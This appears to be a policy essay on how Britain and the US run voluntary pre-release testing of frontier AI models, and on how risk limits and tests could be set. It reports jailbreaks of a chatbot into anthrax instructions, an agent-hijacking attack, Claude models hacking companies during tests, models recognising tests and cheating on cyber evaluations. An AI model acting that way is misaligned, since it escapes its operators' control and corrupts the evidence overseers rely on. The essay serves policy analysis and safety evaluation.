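# Judging whether voluntary frontier AI testing protects the public, and who makes that judgment

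## How voluntary testing of frontier AI works today

On 3 August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for artificial intelligence, told Reuters that the government would consider regulating the most advanced AI models if voluntary testing before release stopped protecting the public well enough. No British law currently requires developers to let anyone else test these models. Developers give outsiders access by agreement and can refuse or withdraw it without legal penalty. Testing in the United States works in broadly the same way.

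The statement leaves open how much protection is enough and who decides that the system has fallen short. The condition about protecting the public comes from Sandle's summary. In the words Sandle quotes, Narayan said more vaguely that ministers would look at regulation if "it feels like regulation might be a way that helps us do that". Narayan added that he cared more about outcomes than about the mechanism. But nobody can check an outcome until someone sets a target and measures progress against it, and in Britain it is not obvious who would do either. The government has not created a dedicated AI regulator, and leaves AI to the existing authorities for fields such as competition, human rights, and health and safety.

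### What the testers look for

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Because one such model can write software, answer questions in chemistry and operate a computer on its own, a developer can infer little from its intended use about the harm it could do. Pre-deployment testing examines a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before the developer releases it to users. Safeguards are measures to prevent people from using those capabilities and to prevent the model from escaping control.

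Two government bodies do the official testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly 100 staff from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's official name since autumn 2026 is also the title of NIST's page on its mandate, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Under that mandate, its staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

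Cyber testing measures how far a model can get in breaking into computer systems. In the spring of 2026, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network far faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. In chemical and biological testing, the worry is that a model could give a would-be attacker missing knowledge, such as a usable recipe for a pathogen or toxic agent. Loss of control, in which a model acts outside what its operators intended, needs no malicious user. Some Claude models did this when they hacked into three companies' systems during cyber tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. AISI also studies whether models recognise a test and behave differently in it, which would make good behaviour in all the other tests weaker evidence.

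### From an access agreement to a test report

Testing starts with an agreement between the government body and the developer. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements cover evaluating models before and after public release, and working in classified settings with experts from other agencies.

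The developer then gives the testers access to the model, often in a form that the public never gets. Developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, so that testers can measure the models' underlying capabilities. When a model with its safeguards in place does not answer, a tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it.

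To test the safeguards, by contrast, a team must try to get past them in the version of the model that users will get. The New York Times watched four AISI experts do this with a chatbot that refused to help with anthrax. They rephrased the request, then used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, and eventually the chatbot produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

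The first joint British and American evaluation, in November 2024, tested both the capabilities and the safeguards of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the updated model completed 90% of the cyber tasks set at a non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level. It did worse than human experts on biological research questions, but beat them in some instances when given bioinformatics tools. The testers also used jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's refusals, to get answers that the safeguards should have blocked. The model is two years old and far behind today's, but results still take the same form. They compare a model with people and with other models, so readers need an outside standard to judge whether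 a score such as 36% is too high.

Testers send what they find to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (the group that simulates attacks), told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. The developer may then publish some findings in its system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and AISI may publish others itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, published its findings six days later.

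### What AISI and CAISI cannot do

AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it depends on developers' goodwill, and they describe its access as under threat. In September, AISI wrote that Anthropic said no organisation outside the United States had access to the later Mythos 5.1 (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Even with access to the leading models, AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train them.

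Within those limits, AISI and CAISI have done considerable testing. AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025, according to a parliamentary answer by Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*. NIST put CAISI's total at more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that remained unreleased. The two figures are hard to compare because one is a count of models and the other of evaluations, and both bodies also test models after release. Narayan made the broader claim to Reuters that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. This claim does not cover Chinese developers, whose models British users can also access.

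Publication of test results appears to depend on the developer's consent and the government's discretion. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. AISI has no regulatory power, so it has no evident way to publish a finding that a developer has a contractual right to keep confidential. The tighter restriction on CAISI came from its own government. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing model assessments, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing, so an outsider who now sees no American report on a model cannot tell whether the model did well, did badly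 or never went to CAISI.

Neither CAISI nor the AI Security Institute (AISI) can stop a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) says that nobody in the US federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. AISI also lacks regulatory powers, and its post *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says AISI does not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

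Commentators disagree about how much this matters. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review with no consequence attached is not meaningful oversight, and that CAISI, which describes itself as industry's main point of contact in government, is not independent of the companies it tests. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Transformer adds that recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. These findings are good evidence that voluntary testing works when a developer wants to know what is wrong with its model. A legal power would exist for developers who would rather not know, or who know and release anyway, and the findings provide no evidence about them.

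### From Bletchley to the White House

The British institute grew out of a meeting in Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute, at first called the AI Safety Institute, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park that November. The Biden administration set up an American body of the same name. The agreements of August 2024 and the joint evaluation followed.

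In January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Later that year, his administration renamed the American institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats the new name as part of a wider shift away from safety. The testing agreements remained in place despite these changes.

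Mythos prompted the next change. By May 2026 the White House was preparing to become what Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) called a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. CAISI gained little from this. The White House had removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. By November CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics told ABC News that CAISI's findings could now be softened to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the agency more influence and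 money. CAISI has $10 million a year, compared with about £66 million for AISI.

### Executive Order 14409 and the Joint Commitment

Two documents set out the current American approach. Trump signed the first, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, decides which models cross that threshold. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, while NIST, CAISI's parent, is only consulted. Because the threshold covers only cyber capabilities, it would not apply to a model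 that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology.

Section 3(b) of the order provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who receive it early. News reports commonly describe the 30 days as coming before public release, but the order places them before release to other trusted partners, which may happen some time before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*. Trump called off the signing of an earlier version because he did not want to slow innovation.

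Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a new model. This limits only the authority officials can derive from section 3 and leaves the government's other legal powers unchanged.

The administration had finished the framework by the beginning of August. On 4 August it met the leading AI companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The text stayed confidential. In September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies had any duty to publish the results of a review or disclose who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive. His account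 is useful, but it comes from the party under review, and outsiders cannot tell what standards Astra had to meet because those standards are secret.

The second document is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, part of what the White House calls its Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for unintended hacking. An internal team is to check that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator is to assess them independently. A committee of the board is to receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

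The commitment is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI Accord*, in the National Law Review, explains that it carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It also doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. Nothing in its four layers ensures that evaluators are independent in the strict sense, meaning that they are outside the developer and their pay and access do not depend on the result. The layers also give government testers no role, so the commitment sits alongside the framework of Executive Order 14409 without strengthening it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the free-market Cato Institute, welcomes the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but finds other questions unanswered. The signatories themselves allowed that "it may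 make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but did not say under what circumstances (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

### Two different triggers

A government that relies on voluntary testing may have to make two decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether to replace the voluntary system or back it with law. A trigger for legislating is a condition that, once met, means the government should do so. The second is what to do about a particular model. A trigger for acting on a model is a condition that, once met, brings a single model or developer under a duty, a review or a ban.

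The same evidence can support legislating but not restricting a particular model, or the reverse. If AISI finds that a model can design a pathogen and the developer withholds it, the voluntary system has worked. That weakens the case for legislating, but the government still has good reason to keep the model under review. If a developer refuses to let AISI test a model that turns out to be harmless, the refusal counts against the voluntary system but gives no grounds for banning the model.

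In 2026 the US government blocked or delayed individual AI models without a licensing law. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of goods and technology abroad, to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. It also issued an executive order that year disclaiming any licensing requirement. According to Transformer, the decision on Mythos and Fable came out of a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect on it. The government had not published conditions for these actions that other developers could have consulted beforehand.

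Britain has the reverse arrangement. Narayan has given a loosely worded ground for legislating, while AISI has no power to act on any model. If its testers found that a new model gave workable instructions for a nerve agent, and the developer still meant to release it, they could warn the company and alert ministers but could not delay the release.

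## Setting the level of risk the public should be protected from

Once AISI had alerted them to a dangerous model, ministers would still have to decide whether the risk was acceptable. Suppose the testers estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone would use the model to kill 50 people. One minister might call that intolerable, while another might accept it because of the model's uses in medicine. Both could agree with the test report and still disagree about the acceptable-risk level, meaning the probability and size of harm that a public authority is prepared to tolerate. Until someone sets that level, a promise that voluntary testing gives "sufficient" protection doesn't commit anyone to a particular limit on risk.

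A usable risk limit must specify the harm, its tolerated probability, the period, and what the limit covers. A limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for each model allows far more total risk than the same limit for all models combined.

Developers currently set most of these risk levels themselves. The UK government's *Emerging processes frontier AI safety*, an early paper on company safety policies, described developers choosing risk thresholds in advance and committing to specific measures at each one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores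 involve some subjective judgement and cover only the written policies, not what developers do. Whatever the scores, a developer that states no tolerance still sets one implicitly when it decides that its safeguards are good enough, and outsiders then have no fixed level to compare against if it starts accepting more risk.

### Four ways to state the level

A numerical ceiling marks the probability above which a stated harm is unacceptable, whatever the benefits. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives such ceilings in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions. For most workers, HSE puts the limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Ceilings appeal on grounds of fairness, because nobody has to bear a risk above the limit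 for other people's benefit. A published number also lets outsiders see when someone relaxes it. HSE reports an argument against such limits, which is that they push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases, alarming the public and leading to precautions that cost more than they are worth. A ceiling by itself also gives a developer just below it no reason to reduce the risk further.

Regulators could instead ask whether a model adds significantly to the risk from tools that people already have. Testers can estimate this by comparing what people achieve with the model and with a search engine and a textbook. Under this standard, a government would not block a model over facts available in any university library. But the result depends on which tools are included in the comparison. If each new model is compared with the last and may be 10% riskier, ten releases could raise the risk to about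 2.6 times its starting level without any of them breaking the rule. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers already measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that standards across the industry could weaken together. A fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed before frontier models, would prevent this drift. Even then, a model could pass when the existing risk is already high, as long as it does not add significantly to that risk. The test may therefore be a fair way to judge the model without establishing that the public is safe.

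British safety law relies heavily on another rule, that whoever creates a risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. In the rule's stricter form, a company must take a precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, which deliberately favours safety. Applying the rule rarely requires an exact probability, because the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) starts from recognised good practice and expects companies to follow it whatever the risk estimates are. Companies must also do more as better precautions become available.

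There is little recognised good practice for frontier AI, and HSE accepts that there may be none for new or little-studied hazards. The best practices among the twelve companies scored by Stelling and colleagues could partly substitute for it. A developer that adopted all of them would score 51% overall, compared with 34% for Anthropic, the highest scorer, and a median of 18%. A regulator could reasonably ask each company why it had not adopted a measure that a competitor already promises to take, although a written promise does not show what the measure costs.

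If a regulator uses reasonable practicability alone, it must accept any remaining risk, however large, when further precautions would be ruinously expensive. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* also sets out a policy of not enforcing reductions in risks that are "purely societally based", where the possible toll across a population causes concern even though each person's own risk is small. This policy weakens the advice quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, its guidance for sites with major accident hazards, that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect large numbers of people dying at once. Many of the feared harms from frontier AI would be societal risks of this kind, so it would be important to copy the British rule without its enforcement policy.

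A government could also leave the level unstated and require only that developers take reasonable care. Courts have long applied that standard to new activities, and it becomes stricter as knowledge improves. But it applies to a developer's conduct, not to the risk that remains, so a developer may take every precaution a careful company would and still expose the public to a danger people would never have accepted. Courts also usually rule after the harm has happened, which is too late for the victims of an engineered pathogen.

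HSE combines several standards. It rules out an activity whose risk is above a ceiling unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Below the ceiling, people tolerate risks for the benefits they bring, on condition that companies keep reducing them as far as reasonably practicable. HSE would not usually ask for further reductions once the yearly risk of death is below about 1 in a million. A similar arrangement would suit frontier AI better than any one standard. A ceiling on the risk of mass casualties would prevent companies from using the cost of safety measures to justify a risk, however high, and the duty to reduce risk further would stop them from treating the ceiling as a target. Comparing a model with existing tools would give evidence of how much risk it adds, and a standard of reasonable care would cover harms that nobody had thought to list.

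### How California and New York define catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, names the harm with some precision. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes from a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

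- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 requires both a large harm and one of the types of conduct it lists, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualties and types of conduct as if any one were enough.

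New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats this definition almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026). The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, aligned some key definitions with California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier version of the bill set a narrower standard for liability, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That wording could have excluded unlikely disasters, which are the main concern here.

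Neither act sets a maximum tolerated probability of catastrophe. "Foreseeable and material" excludes fanciful risks, but one reader could take it to mean 1 in 100 a year and another 1 in 100,000. Both acts require large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but let the developers choose those thresholds. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which gives it some reason to write a framework that is hard to break. Both legislatures mention developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but only in the acts' introductory findings, not among the duties.

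California lowered the casualty threshold in SB 53 from more than 100 people to more than 50 while drafting the law, according to successive State Assembly analyses. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI catastrophe as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, and finds this consistent with both SB 53 and the most severe tier in China's natural disaster relief plan. However, no calculation shows that 50 is the right number, and any such threshold excludes some harms.

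An attack that killed 40 people would fall below the threshold unless it also destroyed more than $1 billion of property. Ten thousand separate frauds costing $200,000 each would also fall below it, because the $2 billion total would not arise from a single incident. The condition about human oversight may matter more. A criminal who closely supervised a model while it shut down hospital computers would seem to fall outside the cyberattack provision, however many patients died. Both acts also exclude information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, a broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. This is a version of the added-risk standard, and because the other source cannot be a foundation model, a developer cannot use another developer's model as an excuse. But it is open to argument whether the exclusion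 applies when a model assembles scattered public facts into a usable recipe.

Accidents that kill far fewer than 50 people can also concern the public. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing commercial providers of adventure activities, even though HSE records that the historic risk of death was low. A narrow definition can still make sense in a law about rare disasters, because it keeps the law from becoming general regulation of software. But a year with no event above the threshold would not show that the public had been well protected.

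### How the EU Code has developers accept risk

The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI focuses on how a developer decides that a risk is acceptable. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the binding duties in the EU's AI Act, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Under Commitment 4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each developer sets its own acceptance criteria for the serious risks it identifies. For the main risks, these must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. A tier for biological risk might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The developer then describes how it will use the tiers and explains why this keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

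The criteria must include a safety margin that allows for tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do, improvements in capability after the assessment, and users getting round the safeguards. A developer may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model. It must also strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision in detail, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

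The duty to state those conditions is especially useful because a reviewer can check later whether they have come about. But the chapter sets no maximum level of risk. Developers have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, though an estimate can be as loose as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with a high impact. Two developers could follow every step and accept risks that differed tenfold, and the Code would give the AI Office no number for deciding which was right.

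The Code specifies four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation of human behaviour, the last of which the American definitions omit. But the experts who led the drafting understood its duties to cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, so many small harms from ordinary models fall outside. The Code also has its own moving baseline, because a developer need not follow the commitment on securing a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but the required protection can fall as downloadable models improve.

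### Sharing one ceiling among ten developers

HSE's policy document, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, proposes that the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based its criteria for such events on a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable.

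Suppose that Britain treated the whole frontier AI industry as one activity under the same ceiling, and that ten developers shared it equally. Each could then impose a yearly risk of at most 1/5,000 ÷ 10 = 1/50,000, or 0.002%. The public would face about a 1% chance of at least one such event over 50 years. Different ways of dividing the ceiling give quite different results:

| How the ceiling applies | Limit for each developer, per year | Risk from all developers, per year |
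|---|---|---|
| Ten developers share it | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Five developers share it | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Fifteen developers share it | 1 in 75,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Ten developers each get the full ceiling | 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 500 |

The calculation takes a good deal for granted:

- The ceiling carries over from chemical plants to AI. HSE applies it directly only to major industrial installations and warns that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crowd crush. Much of the risk from AI also comes from people who choose to attack and who adapt to defences, unlike valves and storage tanks.
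- The industry counts as a single activity. HSE's own examples are a chemical site under one company's control, a pipeline and a railway line. If each developer resembles a separate site, the last row of the table applies.
- There are ten developers. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to between 5 and 15.
- Every developer deserves an equal share, although one may have far more users or a far more capable model than another.
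- The ten risks add up. For rare events this is very nearly true, and the sum never understates the chance of at least one event. But if an attacker combines models from two developers, it is unclear whose share the resulting risk belongs to.
- Each share covers everything that a developer has in use. A developer with five models would have to divide it again, giving 1 in 250,000 for each.
- Only deaths count, so the number does not transfer directly to SB 53, which also counts serious injuries.
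- An event that kills 5,000 people needs no separate limit. If the tolerated frequency instead fell in proportion to the number killed, each developer's limit for events of that size would be 1 in 5 million a year.

Lawmakers should not copy 1 in 50,000 straight into law. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and 1 in 5,000 is the most risk it would tolerate, not the level at which a company may stop reducing risk. The 1 in 50,000 figure is useful because anyone who finds it too strict has to explain why frontier AI should be allowed to endanger more people than a chemical works, perhaps because its benefits are greater, while those who find it too lax have to say what lower number would justify the cost. Whether any test could show that a model meets such a level is a separate problem.

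### Whether AI risks can have probabilities

Many people would reject this arithmetic because they think nobody can estimate the probabilities. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, writes in a foreword to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that risk management frameworks remain immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence. Engineers can study past leaks and fires at chemical plants, but frontier models have no comparable record of mass-casualty events, and each new model may behave differently from the last. Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to recognise a test. An invented number can also do harm, because it looks more scientific than an admission of ignorance and a company that chooses the assumptions can steer the result.

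HSE faced a similar objection over nuclear power from many experts, who thought that quantifying the risks was too uncertain and too difficult for the public to understand. HSE answered that the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks and how companies control them. This is a good reason to publish what is known, but it does not make poor estimates more accurate.

A more persuasive reply is that people who decline to estimate a risk still make a judgement about it. A minister with the power to stop a release would presumably do so if the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack were 1 in 10, and allow it if the chance were 1 in a billion. The minister's limit lies somewhere between the two, and a minister who allows a release has treated the model as falling below that limit, even if nobody wrote it down. Developers already make such judgements. In 2025, according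 to Bengio and colleagues, several companies could not rule out from their testing that new models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. They had not shown that the risk was zero, so they must have judged the remaining risk acceptable, which in Britain is a judgement the developer makes.

The reply shows that somebody is making a judgement, but not that the judgement can be precise. An honest estimate might range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. A ceiling of 1 in 50,000 would fall inside that range, and more arithmetic would not settle whether the risk was below it. In such cases, HSE allows regulators to give more weight to how bad the consequences would be than to how likely they are. It also warns against "paralysis by analysis", in which the need for more information becomes an excuse to put off a decision.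 Regulators have sometimes acted because a hazard was hard to control. British regulations of 1967 banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure was very difficult to control and the health effects could be severe.

If ministers accepted a Commons committee's call for defined risk thresholds, they would also need a rule for risk estimates that range from below a threshold to above it. The rule would determine whether the developer has to wait for better evidence or the public bears the risk while testers look for it.

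## Deciding what a test must show

A minister who has set a risk threshold must still judge whether a model exceeds it. The evidence will usually be a short result, for instance that testers could not get a new model to help with a nerve agent. Even if it is accurate, that result supports a claim that the public is protected only if several other conditions are met. The testers must have had the version that users will get, with enough access, time and computing power to examine it, and they must have tried hard to bring out what it can do. Someone must also have tested the safeguards, and the developer must have decided in advance how it would respond to a bad result.

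### The right version, with enough access

Developers keep changing a model before and after its release, so testers may examine a version that the public never uses. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, a version that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls near-final and representative. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI that the version was representative. They could check this if the test report identified the exact version tested and the developer later listed every change it made before release.

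One version of a model passing a test is only weak evidence that the next version would pass. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's admission that the model's resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, so the company had to adjust which high-risk requests the model refuses.

Testing a model alone can also miss flaws in the product built around it. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two security flaws that they at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the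 user on other websites.

Poor access is harder to spot from outside than a wrong version. One sign is an odd comparison, such as one that skips the previous model. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, but not that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. So it compared how often Astra recognised a test with the rate for the older GPT-5.5. Another sign is a low score with no explanation of why the model failed, because a model whose tools break halfway gets the same zero as one that cannot do the task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a staff review of 6,390 records of test runs, which found refusals and faulty tools among the quality problems.

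### How small budgets hide capability

Testers cap how long a model may work on a task, usually by limiting the number of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. Caps keep tests affordable and comparable. According to AISI, they did little harm until recently, because most models got stuck early and a higher cap seldom helped.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how test results changed when its researchers raised the token caps. They measured cyber tasks by how long a skilled human would need, then estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, that estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tests only when they had at least 10 million tokens. No model finished the 20-hour attack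 on a simulated corporate network with less than 30 million tokens.

A fixed cap on tokens also understates how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens than their predecessors do. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of progress was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that relied on tests with small token budgets would therefore underestimate both how capable models were and how quickly it needed to act.

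This failure is easy to see if testers publish scores at several computing budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the result is a minimum for what the model can do. If the score has levelled off, more computing is unlikely to change it. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to define the smallest one that gives an informative result.

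Testers also need calendar time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and high-throughput access for only two. Because the time was so short and the model so often recognised that it was being tested, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

### Tests that models outgrow

Even with a generous budget, a test measures only what the testers can draw out of the model. Better prompts, better tools or human guidance could raise its score, and AISI points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show by how much. Two evaluations of GPT-6 Astra show how much a negative finding can understate what a model can do. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2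 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every run it completed.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. The models started with network access but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI spent five months building the simulation, without deliberately adding a way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had capped each attempt at 50 million tokens, it would have recorded at least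 half of those successes as failures.

The two evaluations used different targets, so both can be right. AISI's network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off one important Windows protection for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI intended. That error made the models look more capable than they were, and small budgets have the opposite effect. Cheating can also inflate scores, and AISI found it in all of its cyber evaluations. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the December result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

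METR, an American research organisation, has reached the limits of its tests across a wider range of work. It estimates the longest tasks a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few are long enough for the strongest models to fail. The test would not distinguish between two models above 16 hours, even if one was far more capable. If a law had set a 30-hour limit, a regulator could not have used METR's tasks to tell whether a model exceeded it.

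### Safeguards, and what happens after a bad result

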